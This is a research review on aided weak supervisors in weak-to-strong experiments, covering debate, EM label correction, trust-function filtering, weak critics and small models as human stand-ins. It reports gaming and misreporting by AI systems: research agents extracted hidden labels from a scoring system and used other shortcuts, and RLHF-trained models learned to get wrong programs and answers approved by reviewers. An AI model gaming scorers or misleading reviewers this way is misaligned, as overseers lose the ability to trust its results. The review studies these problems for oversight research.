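Talking to the model raised accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but accepting all its answers would have scored 75%. Reading both arguments brought no significant overall benefit, though it did make people less deferential. They typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three, compared with five for people who hadn't read the arguments. They were also more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

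The second experiment gave people more time and a way to check GPT-4's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

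| Help before the research | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's answer | 53 or so | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and suggested questions | 53 or so | 73% |
| None | 10 | 73% |

The suggested questions didn't help, perhaps because too few of them were useful. Experts thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second group, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people took support for any part of GPT-4's explanation as support for its conclusion.

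Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not randomly vary whether people saw the answer before or after their research. The ten who never saw it were a separate group, and their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. The easiest pages to find may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, in which case people who never saw its answer would tend to make the same mistake. A larger group without the answer could test this. The same comparison would be easy to run on a model judge by having it research or solve the problem before it reads the proposed solution.

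## Gains obtained without a better-informed labeler

Giving a labeler reasoning time, references or a critic takes extra compute, and students trained only on the resulting labels have usually gained a few points at most. Researchers can also leave the labeler unaided and correct its labels with the strong model's help, discard the labels it probably got wrong, or ask it for a comment instead of a label. Results from 2026 suggest that these methods can raise the student's score a great deal. An aided labeler should therefore have to outperform them as well as plain training on unaided labels.

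### Correcting labels with the strong model

Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as autonomous research agents, look for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Each label indicates which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days and cost about $18,000.

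The weak teacher was the same small model throughout, and some of the agents' improvements were very simple. One method reached a PGR of 0.68 by training the student on the half of the labels that the teacher is most confident about, then continuing on all of them at half the learning rate. This change to the order of the training data did better than an aid that raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.50, which would look impressive next to the human-tuned baseline.

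A more elaborate method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each item, corrects its labels accordingly, and achieves a PGR of 0.78. It uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden values, here the correct labels, and updating the model used to estimate them.

1. The strong model, before any training, reads each pair of replies under several prompts and in both orders. Its average preference gives a starting probability $\pi$ that reply A is better.
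2. The method estimates $t$, the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better, and $f$, the chance that it picks A when B is better. Both depend on the item, including how confident the teacher is and whether the strong model agrees with it. The method has no correct labels to work from, so it looks for the values that best explain the labels the teacher gave.
3. If the teacher picked A, Bayes' rule gives the probability that A really is better:

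$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

4. The student trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
5. The trained student's predictions help to re-estimate $t$ and $f$, and the method recalculates the probabilities. It goes through steps 4 and 5 twice.

Suppose the strong model gives A a 30% chance of being better, but the teacher picks A. If the teacher is reliable on such items, with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, the probability rises to 79%. With $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.4$, it rises only to 46%, so the corrected label still favours B. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, the teacher's choice carries no information and the probability stays at 30%.

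The method treats agreement between the two models as evidence that both are right, which is a weakness when they share a bias. Suppose both tend to prefer longer replies. The strong model gives a longer but worse reply an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher also picks it. With $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.3$, the method raises that probability to 91%.

### Shortcuts, transfer and a production trial

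The agents could submit predictions for scoring an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. The best score from many attempts will tend to overstate how well a method works.

Some agents also found ways around the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most frequent answer to each problem was usually right and used it in place of the teacher's label. On programming, agents worked out which programs came from the same model and which of these groups were more often correct. They also wrote unit tests and ran the programs. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries, according to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated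 Alignment Researchers* (2026).

Two of these tricks, taking the most common answer and running code, resemble aids that other researchers deliberately give to labelers. They counted as cheating here because they bypass the weak teacher and the strong student, but someone who only wanted accurate labels would welcome them. Experiments with aided supervisors could have a similar problem if an aid improves the labels by exploiting a quirk of the dataset. Harder test questions may not expose this, since some of the agents' shortcuts in mathematics and programming worked on those too.

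Testing a method on a different kind of task is a better check. Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat preferences and retuned only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it still scored about twice the human-tuned baseline. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on programming. It relies heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which are much less accurate for code.

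A later project with similar agents, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), added some protection against cheating. A monitor must approve the agents' code, and a separate evaluator keeps the held-out data away from them.

Wen and colleagues also tried the EM method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method gained 0.5 points, within the noise. The base model's single-token preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and the researchers had not tried having the model use chain of thought before choosing. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as the EM method, which scored 0.78, not 0.97.

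The strong model would do that reasoning, in step 1, and the weak teacher would still label as quickly as before. If the change worked, it would show that reasoning draws out more of what the strong model knows, but it would not be evidence about giving human overseers more time.

### Discarding labels the teacher probably got wrong

A model's internal activity can indicate that an answer is wrong even when the answer itself looks confident. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use this to filter weak labels. They take the teacher's hidden state, the list of numbers in its last layer, as it finishes each answer. On questions with known answers, they train a small neural network, which they call a trust function, to estimate from the hidden state the probability that the answer is correct. They then apply it to questions without known answers and train the student only on the labels with the highest scores.

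For general knowledge, the trust function was trained on MMLU and filtered labels for five other multiple-choice datasets. For mathematics, it was also trained on one dataset and filtered labels for another. The chess puzzles all came from the same collection. Within each row of the table, every student trained on the same number of examples.

| Task and models | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
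|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| AIME mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| MATH-500, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

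In the first row, filtering added 6.2 points to the student's score. Simpler filters added less. Keeping the answers to which the teacher assigned the highest probability gave a score of 75.1, and keeping those on which two teachers agreed gave 76.7. The hidden state evidently contains information about correctness that the teacher's output does not.

The AIME result is weaker evidence for filtering, because random weak labels did almost as well as correct ones. Other researchers have found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when trained with wrong rewards. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a Llama student, which should be less prone to this. Random weak labels lowered its score by 2.8 points, while trusted labels raised it by 5.3.

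In the first chess row, the student trained on trusted weak labels outscored the one trained on correct labels, but the two trained on different puzzles. The trust function chose the first student's puzzles, while the second student got an ordinary sample. A student trained on the chosen puzzles with the official solutions in place of the teacher's moves scored 43.6. The choice of puzzles therefore explains nearly all of the lead, and a fair ceiling would have used the same puzzles.

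Filtering is no free substitute for better labels, though. The trust function for general knowledge learned from about 100,000 MMLU questions with correct answers. The student could have trained on those answers directly, but the baselines don't include such a student. Far fewer answers might be enough for the filter. In a chess test, a trust function trained on 1,000 puzzles had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.96 for 50,000. (AUC is the chance that the filter scores a random correct label above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

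The known answers also have to come from a similar kind of task. A trust function trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.56 on multiple-choice questions.

Another difficulty is deciding how many labels to keep. In the knowledge and mathematics experiments, the researchers used the true answers to count how many of the teacher's labels were right and set the number from that. They used the same number for every filter, so the comparison between filters is fair, but an overseer without the answers couldn't do this. They also tested a more practical rule on chess. Among $n$ labels that score above some threshold and have been checked, let $\hat r$ be the share that are wrong. With probability $1-\delta$, the true error rate above that threshold is at most

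$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The rule picks the lowest threshold at which this bound stays under a target, such as 10%. With 3,000 checked puzzles, it kept 16% of the labels, and their actual error rate was below 10%. The guarantee applies to a threshold fixed in advance, but the rule tries thousands. After a correction for this, no threshold met the target.

Filtering also removes most of the hard questions. On a set of olympiad-style problems, the trust function for the 1.7B teacher kept 239 of the 335 easiest and 14 of the 890 hardest. This matters less when unlabeled questions are plentiful, as in chess. The Qwen3 teacher finds the right move in about 7% of puzzles, so collecting 50,000 labels that are 95% correct would take roughly 700,000 puzzles, even if the filter kept every correct answer. An overseer with only a few thousand hard questions would have very few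 left after filtering.

In a small test from the same project, Uzunoğlu and colleagues had the teacher write out short reasoning before answering the multiple-choice questions, but this did not meaningfully improve the results. They suggest that the trust function already captures the most useful signs of correctness. Another possible explanation is that small base models reason badly. The researchers also give no figures for this comparison, so it would be worth repeating with a teacher trained to reason.

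### Asking for a critique instead of a label

A weak model that can't solve a problem may still notice that an answer skips a condition. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a strong model answer a question, a weak model criticize the answer, and the strong model revise it. This reverses the arrangement in Elasky and colleagues' debates, where strong critics helped weak judges.

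The experiments tested Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) on GPQA's Diamond subset and the instruction-following test IFEval. They tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, both in thinking mode, on 60 AIME problems. When a model gets 16 attempts, a question counts as solved if any final answer is right.

| Test | Alone, 1 attempt | With critique, 1 attempt | Alone, 16 attempts | With critique, 16 attempts | "Worst" critique, 16 attempts |
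|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 | 88.0 |
| AIME, thinking mode | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 | – |

Only the IFEval gain is large at one attempt. The GPQA gain is about three questions out of 198, and the AIME gain is two problems out of 60. Notably, the weak Qwen model's critiques didn't hurt on AIME, even though it solves only 40% of the problems by itself. But a gain of two problems could easily be chance, and the critiques made no difference with two or four attempts. There was also no critic with thinking mode off, so the AIME result can't show whether reasoning time makes a weak model a better critic.

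The GPQA gain at 16 attempts looks more substantial, but this measure rises with variety as well as accuracy. With four options per question, someone guessing at random 16 times would pick the right one at least once on 99% of questions. Critiques may have raised the score partly by pushing the strong model to try different options.

The comparison most needs a condition in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. The strong model gets a second look at its answer only when it has a critic, and on IFEval a second look could be enough to notice a missing heading or an excess word.

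The "worst" critiques give some idea of how much the model gains just from revising its answer. For each question, Jin and colleagues searched for a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and used it for all 16 revisions. On IFEval, the model still scored 10 points higher than it did alone, compared with 13 points higher with ordinary critiques. Many questions may have had no such harmful critique, so the "worst" condition is milder than its name suggests. Even so, most of the IFEval gain probably comes from revising. On GPQA, the worst critiques removed the whole gain, which fits Jin and colleagues' conclusion that critique quality matters.

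Critiques also use more compute, because each attempt requires two answers from the strong model and a critique from the weak one. Comparing 8 attempts with critiques against 16 without roughly corrects for this. With critiques, the strong model still scores higher on IFEval (88.1 to 77.8) and GPQA (86.4 to 83.8), but on AIME it does slightly better alone (86.7 to 85.0).

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to do without the weak critic. For each training question, the strong model wrote eight answers, the weak model critiqued them, and the strong model revised them. The researchers kept a critique if it was relevant and useful and the revised answer was correct. They then trained the strong model, without showing it the critique, to give each token of its original answer the probability it would have given that token after seeing the critique.

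The best average accuracy during training was 68.7 on IFEval, up from 61.6, and 42.7 on 121 held-out GPQA questions, up from 38.2. On GPQA, the model peaked about halfway through training and finished at 39.3, only about a point above where it started.

The filter checks revised answers against an answer key, so this training uses more than weak supervision. The filter also keeps critiques of answers that were already correct, as long as the revised answers are correct too. Someone with an answer key could reward the strong model for correct answers without using the weak model at all. The training experiments don't include this baseline, so they don't show how much the critiques contributed. Without an answer key, the filter could use the weak model's own judgment of the revised answer, which would be closer to the situation of an overseer who can't solve the problem.

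### When the labeler is consistently wrong

Repairing or filtering labels can replace better labeling when the labeler's mistakes can be detected, either from another source or from the labeler's own uncertainty. The EM method can correct a wrong label if the strong model's own prediction is more accurate, and a trust function can discard a label if the teacher's hidden state indicates uncertainty. Neither is likely to work when the labeler makes the same mistake consistently and with high confidence, and the strong model makes it too.

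Suppose a medical guideline has lowered the safe dose of a drug, and both models learned the old dose from older texts. The labeler gives the old dose on every attempt, so voting over its attempts doesn't help. Its hidden state probably looks like that of a model recalling a familiar fact. The strong model also gives the old dose, so the EM method becomes more confident in it. A critique from the labeler would at best leave the error unchanged. Looking up the current guideline would fix the label, because it adds a fact that neither model has.

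Li and Cai show why more unlabeled data would not help. If the correct answer is $f$ and the labeler's error is $e$, then for any shift $h$,

$$f + e = (f + h) + (e - h).$$

The labels are the same whether the truth is $f$ or $f + h$, so some information about the truth has to come from elsewhere, though a little may be enough. For a linear student with $m$ supervisors, the choice of how much weight to give each supervisor depends on at most $m - 1$ unknown quantities, however complex the student is. These can be estimated from a modest number of correct labels. Better weights still can't remove an error that all the supervisors share.

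Medical imaging provides some evidence of how much consistent errors matter. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used a large image-and-text model to label scans for much smaller students, so theirs is not a weak-to-strong experiment. They compared the model's labels with correct labels that they had randomly flipped at the model's error rate. Students trained on the model's labels had an AUC 0.09 to 0.11 lower on tissue samples and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on skin images. On chest X-rays, they did slightly better than students trained on the randomly flipped labels, because the model could roughly separate normal from abnormal scans, which still gave information about many conditions.

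Adjusting the training only partly reduced the harm from weak labels. On skin images, training methods designed for noisy labels recovered 0.11 to 0.13 AUC when the students also had 1,000 correct labels. The methods did not change the point past which students did better without the weak labels, which was between 20 and 50 correct labels.

The model had an AUC of 0.284 on the "No Finding" category of the X-ray data, so it tended to rank the scans backwards. Reversing its scores would give an AUC of 0.716. Consistent errors like this can't be recognized from the labels alone, but they are easy to fix once someone has checked a few of the labels.

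A consistent error can also come from a misleading pattern in the data, such as a background that usually appears with one kind of object. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This method needs no correct labels, but it could work only if the student is less confident where the pattern misleads it. A student that has fully learned the pattern would presumably be confident on those examples too.

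Checking a sample of labels works best for common blind spots. If the outdated drug dose affects one item in a thousand, a random sample of 100 will probably miss it. A labeler that looks things up can correct each such item if its search finds the right page.

An experimenter could test whether an aid adds anything beyond filtering or correction by training four students, on aided and unaided labels, each with and without filtering or correction. The filter should learn from the same number of correct answers for both sets of labels, and the unaided condition should get the compute that the aid would have used. If the aid adds three points under plain training and nothing after filtering, it mostly fixed labels that the filter would have discarded. The most informative items are those where the unaided labeler gives the same wrong answer every time and the trust function still scores it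 highly. If retrieval or a code interpreter corrects those labels and the student improves on similar questions, the aid has produced a gain that no treatment of the unaided labels could have produced.

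## Whether aided models resemble people who deliberate

Weak-to-strong experiments use a small model as a stand-in for a person, and an aid can improve the model's labels without making it a better stand-in. For example, looking up the current drug guideline improves a label whether a person or a model does it. A small model that reasons, searches and revises works more like a careful person than one that answers at once, but it may still get different questions wrong than a person would.

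How closely an aided model must resemble people depends on the experiment. Researchers who want to find out which aids would help human overseers need a model that gains from those aids as people do, while predicting what a student would learn from people's labels requires a model that makes the same mistakes as people. A model that is right as often as people may not meet either requirement.

### The case for small stand-ins

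Burns and colleagues give mostly practical reasons for replacing people with small models. Researchers can use any pair of models on any task with known answers, and they get results quickly because they don't have to recruit anyone. *Protocol evaluations*, a post about testing oversight methods, treats non-expert people and small models as two ways of limiting the quality of the labor that goes into a method. Ansh is willing to treat a small model as a proxy for a person if it is the only model in the experiment trained on correct answers from the same kind of task. Ansh proposes this only for strong models that aren't scheming against their overseers. For scheming models, Ansh proposes a test in which one team builds models that try to undermine another team's method.

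The main argument for adding aids is that human overseers will have them. Suppose a person with an hour and a search engine would label 85% of items correctly, while a small classifier gets 65%. An experiment with the classifier would then simulate a much worse overseer than developers will have.

One could answer that the classifier is a cautious choice, since a student that learns well from poor labels should learn even better from a person's. But this assumes that accuracy is what matters most about the labels. Burns and colleagues list two main differences between their experiment and the real problem, and both suggest that their results are too optimistic:

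- **Imitation.** Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they train on so much human writing. A student could therefore learn to reproduce its human overseers' mistakes. Today's students have had no such practice at predicting small models, and larger students may even find it harder to imitate them.
- **Pretraining data.** The student has probably already seen human answers to questions like the ones in the test, such as SciQ's simple science questions. An ability that goes beyond any human's might never appear in the data, so weak labels might not draw it out as easily.

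Burns and colleagues tested the second concern with images, and a student that had seen no labels in pretraining still did much better than its weak supervisor. To check that the differences aren't severe, they suggest having third-grade children supervise the strongest current models. None of the weak-to-strong experiments described so far did anything like this.

Aiding the supervisor doesn't change what the student saw in pretraining, but it could make the imitation problem more realistic if reasoning in human-like prose leads a small model to make human-like mistakes. The student might then copy more of those mistakes and score lower, so a drop in PGR could be a sign of a better simulation.

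### Scoring as well as a person

Two labelers can have the same accuracy for very different reasons. Skilled non-experts who tried GPQA's science questions with full web access spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average and still got only about a third right, when guessing would give a quarter. Yuan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student model scored about the same, perhaps on a different selection of questions, after training on solutions with wrong answers. It probably reached that score partly by learning to format its answers.

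A person's accuracy also depends on having time to use the help. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage from the QuALITY dataset. The participants could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. Before any further training of the model, they misjudged 41% to 43% of its answers. Random guessing would get 50% wrong.

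In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people who never saw the text did much better, picking the right answer 88% of the time after reading a debate with quotations checked against the story. The comparison is rough, because these judges had weeks of practice and the study used only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly. Still, a few relevant quotations may be more useful to a hurried person than the whole text.

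Kenton and colleagues found the reverse in models, which did best when they read the article themselves. A model can read a long article in seconds. If that explains the difference, an experiment on models could lead researchers to choose the wrong aid for people with limited time. Researchers would have to match how much of each aid the labeler can use, as well as the aid itself.

### Gaining from the same help

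Khan and colleagues had people and models judge questions about stories they couldn't read. The model judge in the table is GPT-4-Turbo, which also wrote the arguments.

| Help for the judge | GPT-4-Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

Debate added 28 points for both people and GPT-4-Turbo, but consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for the model. Testing only the model would therefore overstate debate's advantage over consultancy for people, which was 10 points rather than 22.

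The judges in Khan and colleagues' study could not read the story being debated, but the model judge was otherwise as capable as the debaters, whereas a small supervisor also lacks skill. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate model judge they compared, so weaker models would presumably match people less well.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models more directly, without a hidden text. The researchers wrote true and false versions of 100 claims about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. A judge picked the version that seemed true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

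| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate only | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People who later discussed it with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 |
| People who later discussed it with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

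The main result for people is the statistically significant 16-point gain in the first row. The other two groups judged a debate in the same way before their discussions, but their gains were smaller and not significant after correction for multiple tests. Judging by the percentages, the groups had 92, 127 and 105 people. Together they went from 48% to 59%, so about 10 points is probably a better estimate of how much the debates helped.

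The contrast with models is less sharp than the title suggests. Most of the models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. To make their starting point more like the people's, Carro and colleagues told each model to hold a true or false belief about the general topic, which brought its starting accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, gains similar to the people's. The other three large models changed by less than 2 points.

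However, a model told to believe something false is an odd substitute for a person who is honestly mistaken. The prompt also told the model to change its view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models handle conflicting instructions.

Gemma 3 4B is the most relevant judge for weak-to-strong experiments because it is about the size of a typical weak supervisor. When it wasn't instructed to hold a belief, it scored well above the people at the start, then fell by 25 points to no better than guessing. A high starting score can explain why a judge doesn't improve, but not why it falls to chance. The other two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, also got worse, though not significantly. An experimenter who used these models to decide whether debate helps human overseers would have got the wrong answer.

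This is good evidence against using an off-the-shelf small model to predict what debate does for people, but weaker evidence against using one trained to read debates, as Lang and colleagues' supervisors were. Carro and colleagues cite a suggestion by Kenton and colleagues that judging debates is unlike answering the direct questions on which developers fine-tune models. Training on debates could remove that difference, but it might also teach a small model to read them in ways that people don't, such as by recognizing which side the strong model argues more fluently.

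The human results are also limited because the researchers wrote the claims themselves and had no experts check them. The task also mostly tests knowledge of unfamiliar facts, so it doesn't show whether people and small models gain equally from help with long chains of reasoning.

### Votes and colleagues

Asking several people for their opinion is another aid that small models can only partly simulate. Carro and colleagues grouped their human judges and took majority votes. Group accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, or from 46% to 65% when more confident judges got more weight. They call voting the best of their group methods, but most of this rise comes from the debate. A single judge in the same data was right 61% of the time after the debate, so voting added between one and four points. Before the debate, most individual answers were wrong and a majority vote slightly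 lowered accuracy, as Condorcet's theorem predicts.

Discussion had little effect on people's accuracy, which stayed at about 62% or 63% when groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold a mixture of true and false beliefs, fell from 49% to 44% accuracy when they had to reach a consensus. When they could disagree, their accuracy barely changed. In these panels, judges in the minority changed their answers far more often than those in the majority, and they gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones.

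Panels of seven judges drawn from several different models improved from 58% to 64% through discussion. The judges also had different personas (varied ages and backgrounds, for example), so the improvement may come from the models, the personas or both. Still, the result suggests that several copies of one small model are a poor substitute for a group of people. Experimenters simulating a panel of raters should at least use different models.

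### Making the same mistakes

Burns and colleagues warn that today's weak models may make different types of errors from those people will make when they supervise superhuman models. Aids could leave this problem untouched even while they raise accuracy. Raw agreement won't reveal it, because two labelers that are usually right will usually agree. A simple correction compares their observed agreement $o$ with the agreement $e$ that one would expect if their mistakes were unrelated. For yes-or-no items and labelers with accuracies $a$ and $b$,

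$$e = ab + (1-a)(1-b), \qquad \kappa = \frac{o-e}{1-e}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 0, the two labelers make the same mistakes no more often than they would by chance, and if it is 1, they always agree. In an invented example, a person labels 70% of the items correctly.

| Labeler | Accuracy | Agreement with the person | Expected agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 60% | 60% | 54% | 0.13 |
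| Aided model | 80% | 65% | 62% | 0.08 |

The aid makes the model more accurate and raises its agreement with the person, but the model's pattern of mistakes becomes less like the person's.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues provide the best evidence that a simple labeler can share people's mistakes. They needed an automatic substitute for human raters of computer programs. In a pilot study, people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers wrote a rule that approves any program that passes the two easiest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. The programs' true correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49, so the rule predicted those verdicts better than a perfect labeler would have.

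Wen, Zhong and colleagues then used the rule as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs. The share of programs that were correct barely rose, but the share that human reviewers approved rose by 14 percentage points. Among wrong programs, approval rose from 30% to 48%. The reviewers were experienced Python programmers who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but some wrong programs passed every test they wrote.

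The model learned to exploit a weakness in the stand-in that real people also had. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model did improve, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The same exploitation occurred on the reading task, where the reward came from a model trained on people's judgments. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%.

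These stand-ins resembled people because the researchers had built them from people's behavior. The weak supervisor in the standard recipe and Ansh's proposed proxy both learn from correct answers, and nothing in that training makes their remaining mistakes more like people's. Training them on people's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, would be more likely to do so. For programming, the two-test rule suggests that a small model with a code interpreter should write a few easy tests to resemble a hurried person. Training it to write harder tests would give better labels but might make it a worse stand-in.

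The study did not vary how much time people had, so it can't show whether an hour per program would have been enough to find the bugs. More time doesn't always help, since Recchia and colleagues found that web research made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

Making a small model more capable probably won't make its mistakes more like a person's either. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that instruction tuning strengthens this trend. They compared different models, not the same model with and without aids. But if aids have a similar effect, an aided supervisor's mistakes will become more like the student's. A person's mistakes probably overlap less with the student's. Goel and colleagues also found that smaller overlap correlates with larger gains, so a person could teach the student more than an equally accurate small model would.

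This points in the opposite direction from Burns and colleagues' worry about imitation. Because a student has read so much human writing, it may easily learn people's mistakes from their labels, even if it doesn't share those mistakes at first. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### What people know that models don't

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts who could question an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot or people working alone, so they seemed to be overseeing it well. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people did worse if they had exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. They suggest that people simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer on the rest.

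The evidence for this is indirect, because people probably had longer conversations about harder questions. If the explanation is right, the gain came from differences between people's knowledge and the chatbot's, not from careful questioning. A small model would have trouble reproducing that gain if it has little knowledge that the larger one lacks. People's advantage would also shrink as large models' knowledge grows.

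Recchia and colleagues also tried to get models to copy the way people check answers. In one attempt, they showed GPT-3.5 a conversation from each of their 192 participants in turn, told it to imitate that person's way of questioning, and tested it on 72 questions on which it normally scored 75%. The best conversation raised its score to 84.9%, but with so many participants and so few questions, a score that high could easily be luck. Recchia and colleagues think the long exchanges may have helped by giving the model more steps in which to correct itself, much as a chain of thought does.

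In another attempt, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 72 records of web research by the two most accurate people in their study. The model then wrote out imaginary research, without searching the web, and used it to answer 362 questions. It did no better than when asked directly, so copying good researchers' steps was evidently not enough to match their results. A version of the SAFE fact checker, which did search the web, brought no improvement either.

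### Testing people and models side by side

No study described here compares people with small models item by item under several aids. Carro and colleagues come closest, and their data are public. But only about three people judged a debate on each of the 100 claims, which is too few to tell which claims people find hard. Other work has compared search-based fact checkers with human annotators, without varying the aids both received.

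A direct test could use 200 new items with reliable answers, divided among statements of fact, programs and questions about long texts. A strong model would propose an answer to each, with about half the answers wrong. People and small models would then label the same items under matching conditions.

| Condition | People | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict | 30 seconds | No reasoning |
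| Time only | 10 minutes | Long chain of thought |
| Time and a source or tool | 10 minutes with a text, search engine or code interpreter | The same source or tool, with reasoning |
| Time and a debate | 10 minutes with a transcript | The same transcript, with reasoning |

The last three conditions all allow ten minutes, so any difference between them comes from the materials. For long texts, some people should get half an hour, to show whether the whole text helps them when they have time to read it.

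Ten people would label each item in each condition, and nobody would see the same item twice. That makes 8,000 judgments and a little over 1,000 hours of work, about as much as Khan and colleagues' study. The researchers could split the ten people into two groups of five and check how well one group's results predict which items the other group gets wrong. This would set a realistic target for the models, as the correlation between two people's verdicts did for the two-test rule.

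The test needs two versions of each small model, one trained on correct answers and the other on people's verdicts. Both would train on separate items. Collecting the verdicts for the second version would take roughly another 1,000 hours if 2,000 further items each got one human label in every condition. Smaller pilots could show whether that many items are needed.

The main comparison is between the small model's mistakes and those of people who had time to think. If $\kappa$ is higher with the aided model than with the unaided one, the aid has made the model a better stand-in for those people. A rise in accuracy alone would not show this. The researchers should also check whether the aids rank in the same order for people and models. If they do, small models would still be useful for choosing between aids, even if their mistakes remain unlike people's.

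Researchers could also train one student on the human labels and another on the small model's labels for the same items, under each condition. They would then compare the students' scores and count how many of its supervisor's mistakes each student repeats on new questions. If the student trained on human labels repeats more of its supervisor's mistakes than the other student does, Burns and colleagues' concern about imitation is justified, and PGR from small supervisors is probably too high.
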